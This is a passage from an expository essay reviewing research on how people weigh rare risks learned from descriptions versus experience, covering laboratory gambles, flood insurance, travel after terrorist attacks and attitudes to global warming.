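People who sample may simply average the results from each button and choose the button with the higher average, without weighing probabilities. When people had seen every possible outcome, 66% of their choices fitted this rule, compared with 89% when they had missed one. After reading the odds, people chose the option with the higher expected value only 55% of the time.

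Someone who follows this rule in Problem 3 takes the certain loss if she has seen one loss of 32 in ten draws, an average loss of 3.2. If she has seen one in eleven, the average is 2.9 and she gambles. She gives every draw in her sample equal weight, but if she has made only a few draws, she wrongly assumes that nothing worse can happen than what she has already seen.

### One familiar option and one described option

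People often compare something they have experienced with something they have only read about, such as when a patient chooses between her usual medicine and a new one described in a leaflet. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) use this example in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* and discuss an earlier experiment by Ert and Trautmann (2014). In that experiment, people read the odds of one gamble and sampled another with the same odds. The more likely the prize was, the more they preferred the gamble they had sampled. The description–experience gap predicts this pattern, but the people who sampled an unlikely prize may not have seen it.

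Tiede and colleagues accounted for what each person had seen. In their first experiment, 219 participants, mostly undergraduates in Konstanz, each made 112 choices. One group read the odds of both options, another sampled both, and a third read about one and sampled the other. The researchers estimated how strongly each group responded to outcomes and probabilities, then repeated the experiment online with a more varied sample.

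The group that read descriptions of both options weighed outcomes and probabilities differently from the group that sampled both. People in the mixed group, who read a description of one option and sampled the other, weighed outcomes and probabilities the same way for both and had no general preference for either. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people put the two kinds of information into a common form to compare them.

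Small samples are still a problem. Suppose an old medicine and a new one each cause a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000. A patient reads about the reaction in the new medicine's leaflet, but she has taken the old one for years without trouble. Even if she weighs what she knows about each medicine in the same way, her experience of the old one doesn't include the reaction.

Tiede and colleagues also describe two 2016 studies, by Glöckner and others and by Kellen and others, that found the opposite of the original pattern. After accounting for how often people had seen a rare event, these studies found that people overweighted it after both description and experience, and more strongly after experience. This is compatible with the 2004 result, because people may give a rare event too little weight when they have rarely or never seen it and too much when they have seen it more often.

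### Extreme outcomes in memory

How much an outcome counts depends on more than its rarity. In 2011 Ludvig and Spetch found a description–experience gap in problems without any rare events. Their participants chose repeatedly between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. People who read such odds usually gamble more to avoid losses than to make gains, but participants who learned the odds from experience did the reverse.

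Ludvig and Spetch explain this by memory for extremes. The largest win and the largest loss in a session stand out, so people over-remember them, which makes gambles for gains more attractive and gambles with losses more frightening. In later experiments, Ludvig, Spetch and Christopher Madan asked people which outcome came to mind first and how often each had occurred. People tended to name the extreme outcomes first and to judge them more common than they had been. This resembles the availability heuristic, except that people have experienced the events themselves.

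When people see only a small sample of outcomes, most never experience a rare, extreme loss and so ignore it, while the few who do may give it too much weight because extreme events are memorable. This memory effect could also explain why Barron and Ursino's students estimated the chance of the largest loss at 27% when it was 15%, although most of them kept gambling. But the effect depends on having an event to remember, so it can't make people worry about a disaster that has never happened to them.

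### Gambling tasks and catastrophes

In the 2004 experiment, people could lose at most 64 cents on a choice, and a "rare" event could have a probability as high as 20%. Wulff and colleagues found no sign that the gap depended on whether people's choices affected their pay. But comparing small payments with none doesn't show how people would choose if a wrong decision could ruin or kill them.

*The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) lists other differences between gambling tasks and real decisions. In the laboratory, the result appears at once, as a number, and participants can easily tell which button produced it. In real life, harm may appear years later, take the form of pain or illness, and have several possible causes. People also learn from what happens to others, which most of these tasks leave out.

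Laboratory results can fail to carry over even to investing, which resembles these tasks more than most decisions do. Participants who sample gambles usually avoid options with a small chance of a very high return, but Olschewski and colleagues note that investors seem to like shares of this kind.

The greatest difference from a catastrophe such as nuclear war is that participants can learn the odds by repeating their draws. A student could see the loss of 32 points several times without losing any points, and then decide to avoid it. She could also draw more to improve her estimate, since 100 draws will almost certainly reveal a 10% event.

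Years of ordinary life are a poor substitute for such draws. A person who lives for 50 years with a 1% annual chance of some disaster has a 61% chance of never seeing it. For a disaster that would kill everyone, the record is even less informative, because anyone alive to check it will find that the disaster hasn't happened, however large the danger was.

The results for described gambles don't transfer directly to nuclear war or AI catastrophe either, because participants in these experiments knew the exact odds. Some people who read about these dangers may give them too much weight, but the experiments can't establish that they do.

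## Warnings combined with experience, and probabilities close to zero

Most of the experiments so far gave people either a description or a chance to sample. Outside the laboratory, people often have both. A man who reads that his town lies on a flood plain may also have lived there for thirty years without a flood.

Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, distinguish four states of knowledge, in which a person has a description of a risk, experience of it, both or neither. Their main example is the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which causes a seizure with fever in 2 to 16 of every 10,000 children.

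| What the person has | Example | What Hertwig and Wulff expect |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | A first-time parent who reads about side effects | She gives the rare seizure too much weight |
| Experience only | A doctor who ignores the statistics and goes by her own patients | She usually gives it too little weight, but perhaps too much after a bad case |
| Both | A doctor who knows the statistics and has given the vaccine many times | Her experience often counts for more than the statistics |
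| Neither | Researchers in Wuhan when the first reports of COVID-19 appeared | No prediction |

Hertwig and Wulff acknowledge that these expectations are extrapolated from gambling experiments. The expectations also depend on what the description includes. Rubella harms between 320 and 1,800 unborn children for every 10,000 unvaccinated people exposed to the virus during a certain stage of pregnancy, compared with 3 to 54 among the vaccinated. A parent who reads about this danger as well as the seizures may overweight both, so the description no longer pushes her against the vaccine.

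At the lower of the two seizure rates, a doctor must give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a seizure, so she may have seen none, like the doctors in the earlier vaccine example.

### When a warning meets a safe record

Hertwig and Wulff expect a warning to work best on people with little experience of a risk, and to become less effective as safe experiences accumulate. They cite experiments by Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in which a warning had less effect on people who had already taken the risk safely. Even people who are warned early may come to take the warning less seriously, as when a factory worker who has read that noise damages hearing can still hear well after each of his first hundred shifts without ear protection.

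In *Experience and description*, Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) suggest that people with no experience to set against a warning may have the opposite problem and respond too strongly. They give terrorist threats and the H1N1 flu pandemic as possible cases, but offer this as an idea for research and do not test it.

It can be reasonable to discount a warning after a safe record, but the rarer the harm, the less the record should weaken the warning. Suppose a woman thinks an activity will harm her either 1 time in 20 or 1 time in 1,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. After 50 safe episodes, she should put the probability of the higher rate at only about 7%. But if the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the same 50 episodes should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%.

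The period that people have in mind matters too. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944. To illustrate how such a record might affect people's beliefs, Hertwig and Wulff use Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n safe days in a row, the chance that the next day is safe is

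(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For someone who has lived there for 20 years, the rule gives a more than 99.9% chance that tomorrow will be safe, but only about a 50% chance that the next 20 years will all be safe. Hertwig and Wulff admit that the rule is a simplistic model, and it ignores everything geologists know about volcanoes. Still, it shows how a person who is right to feel safe about tomorrow can be wrong to feel safe about the coming decades. Residents may also stay for reasons unrelated to how they see the danger, such as work and family.

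When prevention succeeds, people rarely experience the harm it prevents. Because of vaccination, most young parents have never seen measles, so they may conclude that it is nothing to worry about. They may also give too much weight to the side effects they read about. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that these two errors together help explain vaccine hesitancy, though they have no data that separate the effects of these errors from those of distrust of doctors or governments.

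### Exact odds and repeated feedback

People who receive a vague warning can reasonably let a safe record lower their estimate of the danger, but they lose that justification when they know the exact odds. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2016), 125 Israeli students chose 25 times in each of 30 problems and could read the odds. They saw no results for the first five choices, but from the sixth choice on, the computer showed them what both options had paid.

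In one problem, the students could lose 1 shekel for certain or take a 5% chance of losing 20, which has the same expected loss. Before feedback, they took the certain loss 51% of the time. After five rounds of feedback, they gambled 65% of the time, according to Erev's later summary, *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. The summary describes this as the reversal of an initial preference for the certain loss, but at 51% the students were indifferent, and the original paper found no sign that they initially overweighted the loss.

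Feedback also made the students less interested in unlikely prizes. The share of choices favouring a 5% chance of winning 20 over a certain 1 fell from 39% before feedback to 33% after. In one problem with a 1% chance of winning about 100, the share choosing the gamble fell from 55% to 43%. A growing taste for risk would have raised these figures, so the students were apparently giving less weight to rare outcomes, good or bad.

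The feedback contained no new information about the odds, because a student who knows that the chance of a loss is 5% learns nothing about it from ten rounds without one. Erev thinks people look for past rounds that resemble the present one and choose what worked best in those. In his illustration, one button gives −1, −1, −1, +2 points in a repeating pattern and the other always gives 0. After 15 rounds, the first button has lost an average of 0.4 points a round. Most people would still press it in round 16, because each earlier run of three losses was followed by a win.

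This is a sensible way to choose when there is a pattern, but when the odds are fixed, it leaves people relying on a few rounds that probably don't include the rare loss.

People do not ignore rare losses altogether, however. In another problem, the students could take a certain 19, or gamble on a 90% chance of winning 20 and a 10% chance of losing 20. They continued to prefer the certain 19, even though the gamble paid more in nine rounds out of ten. The gamble was worth 16 on average, so choosing it would have cost them an average of 3 per round. In the problem with equal expected losses, gambling cost them nothing on average.

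Repetition has a similar effect on insurance choices. Royal (2016), in *Dynamics in Risk Taking with a Low-Probability Hazard*, simulated an infrequent environmental disaster with real money at stake. People took more risk when they made repeated choices about the disaster than when they made only one.

### News of disasters elsewhere

People also learn about disasters from reports of what happens to others. *Disaster reporting may encourage people to live in riskier places* (Newell, 2015) describes an experiment that Newell and three colleagues published in *Nature Climate Change*. In each of 400 rounds, participants chose which of three simulated villages to live in. One was safe but earned them few points. The other two earned them more, but residents could lose many points in a disaster. Disasters struck one of these villages in 10 of every 100 rounds and hit a few houses, while they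 struck the other in 1 of every 100 rounds and hit many more, so any given house was equally at risk in both.

Participants knew these risks from the start, and the groups differed only in the news they received. One group learned whether a disaster had hit their own house, another whether it had hit any house in their village, and another whether it had hit any house in either risky village. The group with the most information took the most risks. Newell attributes this to full reports repeatedly showing people that most of the time nothing bad happens in risky places.

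This explanation works best for people in the safe village, who learn how the risky villages are doing only from reports. In about 89% of rounds (0.9 × 0.99, if the disasters are independent), the reports show no disaster in either risky village. Someone who lives in a risky village has less to learn from the reports, since she can see that her own house is unharmed in about 99% of rounds.

*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students chose among these villages. An on-screen panel showed how often disasters struck, how many houses they hit and how much damage they did. When all three villages had the same expected payoff, students chose a risky one 59% of the time. When heavier damage made the risky villages worth 25% less than the safe one, students still chose a risky one 48% of the time, despite the panel's information.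 The stakes were low, however, as each student was playing for a bonus of only about $2.50.

The students were much more likely to move after losing points in a disaster, and slightly more likely to move after one that hit their neighbours but missed them. News of a disaster may therefore make people a little more careful, while the more frequent news that nothing happened makes them less careful overall.

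Descriptions don't always have this effect. Liang and colleagues note that the warnings studied by Barron, Leider and Stack reduced risk-taking, whereas Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that summaries made people underweight rare events even more. This may be because people learn what could go wrong from a warning, but mostly see in a running summary that nothing has gone wrong so far.

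Newell recommends reporting how many disasters have occurred over a long period, such as ten major floods in 50 years, instead of calling each one a "one-in-50-year event". He also cautions against generalising too far from one simulated world.

### Overestimating an event and still ignoring it

People may take such risks without believing that a disaster is unlikely. In the experiment that Barron and Ursino reported, students overestimated the chance of losing 20 points and mostly gambled anyway. The same experiment appeared earlier in Barron and Yechiam (2009), *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The experiment alone also can't rule out that the students gambled simply because they disliked accepting a certain loss.

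Barron and Yechiam's further experiments make that explanation less likely. Students chose 400 times between a guaranteed amount and a gamble, and in the last 200 rounds they also estimated the chance of the rare outcome. The researchers combined the figures for the first two problems in the table because the results hardly differed.

| Certain option | Gamble | Average estimate of the 15% chance | Chose the gamble |
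|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1.3 | 15% chance of losing 3, otherwise lose 1 | 22% | 81% |
| Win 2.7 | 15% chance of winning only 1, otherwise win 3 | 22% | 81% |
| Win 2.7 | 15% chance of winning 18, otherwise nothing | 21% | 23% |

Students who could only win points gambled when the rare outcome was a disappointment, and mostly refused when it was a large prize. Giving the rare outcome too little weight explains both choices, while neither a taste for gambling nor a dislike of certain losses does. By the students' own average estimate, the gamble with the prize of 18 was worth 3.78 points, much more than the 2.7 points they could have had for certain. All 20 students in that experiment overestimated the chance of the prize but chose as if it were less likely than it was.

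Barron and Yechiam attribute the high estimates to availability, since rare events stand out in memory, and they attribute the choices to reliance on small samples. Part of the overestimation may be noise, though. A guess about a 15% chance can be at most 15 percentage points too low but up to 85 too high, so careless guesses raise the average.

Beliefs still had some influence on choices. In the experiment with the first two problems, students who thought the bad outcome more likely tended to gamble less (correlation −0.48). Persuading people that a danger is more likely may therefore make them somewhat more careful, even if they remain less careful than their own estimate justifies.

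Belief and caution can move in opposite directions. In the earlier experiment with the loss of 20, students were less likely to gamble immediately after that loss, but they thought another one was less likely. Barron and Yechiam looked for the same pattern in a real danger. In the summer of 2002, after suicide bombers had struck Israel on 71 of 700 days, they questioned 85 students using five-point scales. One group rated their caution at 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. The other group rated the chance of an attack at 2.21 after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day without one.

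Attacks had in fact been almost twice as likely on the day after an attack, although this difference could be due to chance. The students' caution thus fitted the record better than their estimates did. But the students reported their behaviour from memory, and different students answered the two sets of questions.

### Very small probabilities

People who have only read about a rare event don't reliably overweight it either. The table compares choices people made from descriptions alone. The figures for a probability of 0.1% are from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, as reported by Erev and his colleagues. The other figures are from the 125 Israeli students. The last column shows how often people chose the option that looks better to someone who overweights the rare outcome.

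| Certain option | Rare outcome | Its probability | Choices consistent with overweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 | Lose 20 | 5% | 51% |
| Lose 5 | Lose 5,000 | 0.1% | About 80% |
| Win 1 | Win 20 | 5% | 39% |
| Win 2 | Win 101, otherwise 1 | 1% | 55% |
| Win 5 | Win 5,000 | 0.1% | 72% |

People show little sign of overweighting probabilities of 5%, but a good deal at 0.1%. Erev and colleagues suggest the tendency may grow as events get rarer. However, the 1979 questions were hypothetical and involved much larger sums, which could also have affected the answers.

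Kahneman and Tversky warned that people may either exaggerate or ignore probabilities close to zero, so the trend can't continue for everyone as the probability approaches zero. Models that forecast natural disaster damage usually overlook these difficulties, according to *Thinking Realistically About Disaster Risk* in Behavioral Scientist.

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey found such a split in a 1993 insurance experiment. When a loss was unlikely, some people would pay little or nothing to insure against it, while others would pay far more than the expected loss.

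An average can hide the difference between people who ignore a small risk and people who overestimate it. Imagine 100 people who can insure against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $1. Sixty offer nothing, as if the loss could not happen, and 40 offer $5, as if its chance were 1 in 200. The average offer is $2, which implies a chance of 1 in 500, although nobody in the group treats the chance that way. A warning that gets the 60 to take the danger seriously may also frighten the 40, who already offer five times the expected loss.

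A standard weighting curve can't describe both groups, because it gives each probability a single weight. A plausible explanation is that people first decide whether a danger is worth thinking about. If they decide it isn't, they ignore it. Otherwise, they picture the loss and lose track of how unlikely it is.

### Dangers without an agreed probability

Many warnings give no probability, so someone who reads that other people's smoke is bad for her health has to estimate the danger before she can weigh it. Her estimate will probably be higher if the warning lists asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease than if it mentions only "health risks", although the general phrase covers all of them. Hertwig and Wulff attribute this prediction to support theory, which holds that people judge an event more likely when its description lists its parts. The reverse happened with the shortened charts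 of car faults, where people hardly noticed the missing causes.

A longer list can correct an estimate that was too low or inflate one that was already too high. Similarly, repeating a statement makes people more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

People may also dislike not knowing the odds. Erev and colleagues had students choose between a 50% chance of winning 10 shekels and an unstated chance of winning the same amount, and the students chose the unstated chance only 37% of the time. If people are equally suspicious of unknown odds of harm, they may be more cautious about a danger when nobody can say how likely it is. But the students were choosing between chances of a small prize, one of them 50%, so the result may not apply to a remote chance of disaster.

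As with perceived risk, we can call a decision weight too high only by comparing it with someone's estimate of the probability. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10. A person who trusts them equally should use the average, about 5%. The first expert will think she exaggerates the danger 500-fold, and the second will think she underestimates it by half.

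Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the description–experience gap has nothing to offer when people have neither experience nor a description of the odds. People then have to reason from comparisons, such as whether a new virus is more like a common cold or MERS, a much deadlier disease. The comparison they choose may determine how worried they are.

### Simulated experience

When the odds are known, people can draw outcomes from a computer model instead of reading a probability. Hertwig and Wulff describe a financial experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues in which students at a German university divided $100 between a risk-free fund and a risky one. Some read the expected return, while others drew possible returns at random, based on historical data, and watched a graph of the results build up on the screen. The students who drew returns put more money into the risky fund and estimated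 its expected return and the chance of a loss more accurately, though the graph may have helped as much as drawing the returns did.

Abel, Cole and Zia (2021) used dice to convey the odds of winning the South African national lottery, which are about the same as the odds of rolling nine sixes at once (1 in 10,077,696). Someone who rolled nine dice every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than three years on average to get nine sixes. Hertwig and Wulff report that this brief game appeared to correct people's beliefs about their chances of winning the lottery.

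Both simulations made people's beliefs more accurate, but the financial one also led them to take more risk. A simulation of a rare disaster could reassure people in the same way, and it could mislead them if they make only a few draws. If the chance of a disaster is 1% each year, someone who draws ten years has about a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If each draw instead represents a 50-year lifetime, it has about a 39% chance of including at least one disaster, so about four in ten draws will include one on average. Most people would form very different impressions of the risk from these two versions, although the annual odds are the same.

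A simulation can also try to reproduce what a disaster feels like. Training centres in Japan use earthquake simulators, which let visitors feel the shaking and practise what to do. Hertwig and Wulff ask whether these simulators convey the threat better than a description can, but the shaking doesn't teach visitors how often strong earthquakes occur.

Simulating the odds requires an accurate model. Experts may disagree about whether the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.01%. Out of ten simulated lifetimes, about four would include a disaster at the higher figure and probably none at the lower one. Participants would learn whichever figure the programmer assumed, and might trust it more because they had seen the results themselves.

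## Behaviour after real disasters

The laboratory results suggest that people who have only heard about a disaster will avoid the danger more than its probability justifies, and that people who repeatedly face a danger without being harmed will become less careful. Travel records, hotel bookings and insurance sales offer a rough test of both predictions.

### Driving instead of flying after 11 September 2001

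On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States, killing about 3,000 people. The following spring, Slovic and Weber wrote that they expected the attacks to score at the extreme of both dread risk and unknown risk, although they knew of no survey that had measured this. People could also take the attacks, like the accident at Three Mile Island, as a signal of worse to come.

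In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that fear of another attack led Americans to fly less after September 11, that some drove instead, and that more people died on the roads as a result. He estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the count to 12 months and raised the estimate to 1,595. For comparison, 256 passengers died on the four hijacked planes.

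The argument depends on driving being much more dangerous than flying. Gigerenzer cites a calculation that a nonstop flight is about as likely to kill a passenger as 12 miles of driving. By that figure, someone who drives 600 miles instead of taking a nonstop flight has about 50 times the risk of dying.

He reached the twelve-month estimate in four steps:

1. For each calendar month, average the number of fatal crashes in 1996–2000. The averages ran from about 2,500 in February to 3,500 in August.
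2. Add nine crashes a month, because the months before the attacks in 2001 were already slightly above these averages.
3. Subtract this baseline from the actual number of fatal crashes in each month from October 2001 to September 2002. The surplus was 317 crashes in the first three months and 1,188 in the next nine, or 1,505 in total.
4. Multiply by 1.06, the average number of deaths per fatal crash, to get 1,595.

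By this method, the first three months account for about 336 deaths, slightly fewer than the 353 in the earlier study. Fatal crashes exceeded the baseline in all 12 months, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the surplus averaged only 125 crashes a month, about 4% of the total, so a modest error in the baseline would change the estimate substantially.

The evidence on travel is less direct, because nobody recorded how many people cancelled a flight and drove instead. Airline passenger miles in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% lower than a year earlier. The table shows how much Americans drove, compared with the same months of the previous year.

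| Period | All roads | Rural interstate highways |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

Driving at first rose most on rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, as we would expect if people were replacing flights. The last row compares traffic with months when it was already unusually high, so it doesn't support Gigerenzer's conclusion that traffic, like fatal crashes, had returned to normal after a year. If 0.9% is normal yearly growth, Americans were still driving about 1.6% more than expected in the winter of 2002–03, although the extra crashes had stopped.

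The extra driving also looks too small to explain all the extra fatal crashes. In the 12 months after the attacks, driving grew about two percentage points faster than before. If fatal crashes rise in proportion to miles driven, the extra driving accounts for roughly 700 of the extra crashes, or about half.

### Stress, security queues and other explanations

*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a 2009 reanalysis by Su and others, which challenged the claim that the rise in American driving in late 2001 was unusual. Driving grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, and the rise in late 2001 was almost exactly what that average would predict. It looks large when compared with the preceding eight months because growth in those months was slow.

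Su and others found no statistically significant nationwide rise in either driving or road deaths. But they compared driving in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in only two earlier years, which can easily miss a rise of two per cent. Road deaths increased in the Northeast, where the attacks had taken place. Traffic citations involving alcohol or drugs also increased there and nowhere else. Su and others therefore suggested that stress had made people drive worse. If they are right, the attacks caused road deaths, but not because people chose to drive instead of fly.

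Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. In the last three months of 2001, the average American drove 27.2 more miles a month than a year earlier, while the usual rise for those months was 9.9 miles. The increase depended weakly on how close a state was to New York and much more on how many miles of highway it had per inhabitant. Road deaths rose with miles driven rather than with closeness to New York.

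The reply makes it likely that driving increased, but stress may still have added to the deaths, which would help explain why the extra miles don't account for all the additional deaths. Ayton and colleagues also cite an analysis by Jonathan Baron that found fatal accidents rose more sharply among out-of-state drivers than among local ones. That fits the idea that people were making long trips by car.

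Even if people did drive instead of flying, dread may not have been the reason. New security checks made flying slower and more unpleasant, and some travellers may have wanted to avoid the queues. The same people heard about the attacks and faced the longer queues, so national records can't separate the effect of dread from that of inconvenience.

Hindsight also makes it easier to call the drivers irrational. Ayton and colleagues point out that more attacks might have followed, and that someone did try to blow up an American airliner 14 weeks later. People had good reason to think flying had become more dangerous than its past record implied. But if a flight was normally as risky as driving 12 miles, flying would have had to become about 50 times as dangerous before a 600-mile drive was safer.

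### Madrid and London

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, looked for the American pattern in Spanish data. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months after the bombings, but road traffic and fatal road accidents also fell.

Gigerenzer gives three possible reasons. Spaniards depend less on cars than Americans do, they had better public transport to return to, and they had lived with terrorist attacks for decades. The third reason fits the laboratory finding that a long safe record weakens caution. But López-Rousseau didn't measure fear, and the first two reasons would explain the result without the third.

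The London bombings of 7 July 2005, which killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus, help a little in choosing between them. Londoners had also lived through decades of bombings. Ayton and colleagues used data from earlier years to predict how many journeys and accidents to expect in each month or four-week period, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers.

Over the nine four-week periods from the attacks to the following March, people made 55.6 million (7.1%) fewer underground journeys than predicted. Counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% above prediction. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were hurt or killed, 214 more than predicted, while car casualties were slightly below prediction. Per trip, cycling in London killed about 16 times as many people as the underground.

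The figure of 214 is probably somewhat too high. Cyclist casualties had already exceeded the prediction by 35 in the first half of the year, before the bombings. If the predictions were too low by the same proportion all year, about 175 extra casualties remain. The cycling counts also covered only some roads, so they can't show how many of the passengers who stopped using the underground took up cycling, if any.

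Still, Londoners' long experience of bombings apparently didn't prevent a reaction. In central London, where drivers paid a daily charge and parking was scarce, a bicycle was a more realistic alternative than a car. The comparison therefore supports Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's view that fear leads to deaths only where a dangerous alternative is readily available. But the evidence is thin, because the comparison includes only one attack per country. The attacks differed in the transport they hit, the number of people they killed and the alternatives available, and researchers can't separate the effects of these differences.

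### Floods at home and floods on television

Floods are better for this purpose because they strike many places in many years. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, studied sales of flood insurance in the United States over 18 years that included 643 flood disasters. He assumed that whether a given community floods in a particular year is a matter of chance. If so, communities that weren't flooded can serve as a comparison for those that were, which makes the study close to a randomised experiment.

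Ordinary home insurance excludes flooding, so owners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy from a federal programme. The price hardly changes after a flood, so when more people buy afterwards, it is probably because they see the danger differently.

After a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per head in the flooded community rose by up to 9%, then declined steadily. After nine years, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The same rise and decline followed if the community flooded again. Sales rose by the same amount after costly floods as after less costly ones, so people were apparently not reacting to new information about how much damage a flood can do.

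A flood adds little to what residents could already have known. Suppose a town has recorded five floods in 50 years and floods again the next year. Someone who uses the whole record should raise her estimate of the yearly chance from 10% to about 12%. Someone who remembers only the five dry years before the new flood would go from 0 in 5 to 1 in 6, or about 17%. Gallagher found that the pattern in the sales could have come from people who gave recent floods more weight, but not from people who used the full 50-year record. The laboratory samplers who relied on recent draws behaved similarly.

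Sales could have fallen back even if residents remembered the flood, because some move away and newcomers never saw it. The American Economic Association (2016), which published the study, notes that sales fell back faster in communities with many new arrivals. The insurance records can't show whether a policy lapsed because the owner stopped worrying or because the owner sold the house.

Gallagher then looked at communities that had stayed dry but received the same local television stations as a flooded one. Those stations carried about three times as many flood stories in a year with a major flood. Insurance sales in the dry communities rose by roughly 3%, about a third of the rise in the flooded ones, and the increase lasted six years. Sales rose more when a larger share of the television area had flooded.

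Within a television area, it made no difference how far viewers lived from the flood or whether the flooded community had a flood history like their own, although a similar history should make a flood more relevant to them. Viewers therefore seem to have reacted to the coverage itself without judging how relevant it was to their own homes.

This is among the clearest evidence that living through a disaster changes people's behaviour more, and for longer, than only hearing about one. The comparison is imperfect because people in flooded communities also watched the news, and many of their own homes stayed dry. The economist Carolyn Kousky argued in 2017 that insurance sales rise after floods mainly because people who receive federal disaster aid have to buy a policy. That requirement can't explain the rise in places that only saw the flood on television, but it could partly explain why sales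 rose more in flooded communities.

News of floods made viewers more careful, but more news led participants in the simulated villages to take more risks. This may be because the participants also received reports of every uneventful round, while television stations do not report days without floods.

The insurance data also fit poorly with the idea that people overweight rare events once they know the odds. Communities display official flood maps, and people buying homes in the riskiest zones, where the yearly chance of a flood is at least 1%, receive documents about the risk. Yet most economists who study the programme think too few people insure. Some owners may decline because policies cost 30–40% more than the expected damage. Others have read the map but have also lived through many years without a flood.

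### Residents and tourists during the attacks in Israel

Between September 2000 and October 2003, attackers killed people in Israel every month, often in cafés, restaurants and hotels. In *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005) used this period to test whether people avoid a risk less after repeatedly facing it unharmed. Israelis kept visiting public places and nearly always came home unhurt, while foreigners who cancelled their trips knew the danger only from reports.

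In October 2000, the first full month of the second intifada, hotel stays in Israel dropped by almost 60% among foreign tourists and by about 10% among Israelis. Over the following year, foreign stays fell by a further 80%, while Israeli stays rose by 20%. Israeli coffee shops also lost customers at first, but their revenues increased in 2002 and 2003. Attacks had not become rarer, so reduced danger can't explain the recovery.

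The researchers also telephoned 152 residents of Haifa. Forty per cent recalled planning to go to local restaurants less often, and 42% of these, about 26 people, had changed their minds after roughly a month. Only one person had changed in the opposite direction. The survey is better evidence than the hotel figures that individuals relaxed over time, but it relies on memory, and more than half of those who planned to cut back didn't report changing their minds.

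The difference between residents and tourists has several other explanations. A tourist can avoid the danger by choosing another country, while an Israeli has to stop going out. Ayton and colleagues add that a hotel stay may have only slightly increased the danger an Israeli already faced at home, whereas a foreigner faced that danger only because of the trip. Some Israelis also went out to show solidarity. The owner of a Haifa restaurant where 16 people had died told the researchers that many customers came to support him when he reopened.

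Hotels also cut their prices, though Israeli stays kept rising after January 2001, when the best offers were available. The comparison a year later, in October 2001, has another problem because it came a month after the attacks in the United States. Many foreigners were avoiding planes altogether, and some Israelis may have taken their holidays at home for the same reason.

Yechiam and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which these differences couldn't matter. Seventy-eight students chose between losing 2 agorot (about half a US cent) in most rounds and losing only 1 agora but with a 0.5% chance of losing 200. The two options had almost the same expected loss, and everyone knew the odds. One group divided 100 rounds between the options in advance, another made a single choice for all 100, and a third chose round by round and saw each result.

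Of the students who chose round by round, 67% mostly took the risky option, compared with about 40% in each of the other groups. Their share of risky choices rose from 58% in the first half to 67% in the second. The paper's overall share of 69% is inconsistent with the figures for the two halves, but the rise doesn't depend on it. Only four of the 24 students suffered the large loss, and all four still took the risky option in most rounds.

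Safe exposure reduced avoidance, as it did in the earlier experiments with stated odds. The same effect may explain some of the recovery at the Israeli cafés, though these results do not show how much. Yechiam and colleagues recommend encouraging people to keep up fairly safe leisure activities after an attack. This is good advice if people's fear is excessive, but these activities would reduce a justified fear just as effectively.

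Hertwig and Wulff offer an example from South Korea. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, along with six nuclear explosions, and a journalist who woke in Seoul to news of a launch found the other hotel guests calmly eating breakfast. But South Koreans reacted quickly to COVID-19, probably because the country had been badly prepared for a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The contrast fits the idea that people become calmer after harmless episodes and more alert after harmful ones. However, missiles that land in the sea are weak evidence about the chance of a war.

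### Why global warming caused so little alarm

Weber argued in 2006 that most people were not frightened by global warming because they knew it mainly from statistics about a distant future. In her account, worry moves people to take precautions, and abstract, delayed harms cause little worry. Few people had suffered serious harm that they could blame on the climate, so experience didn't alarm them either. This seems to contradict the finding that people overweight rare events when they read about them, since a described catastrophe should then have worried them too much.

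The contradiction is smaller than it looks. The laboratory result applies to unlikely losses that have stated odds and could happen immediately. Scientists described global warming as likely and gradual, and people tend to underweight likely losses. People can also overweight a danger without feeling alarmed by it. Those who read about the climate also had their own experience of the weather, which still seemed normal in most places and most years. Weber's proposed remedy was to make people feel the consequences, for example by simulating what warming would do to places they know and value.

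## Nuclear war: a catastrophe most people know through images and testimony

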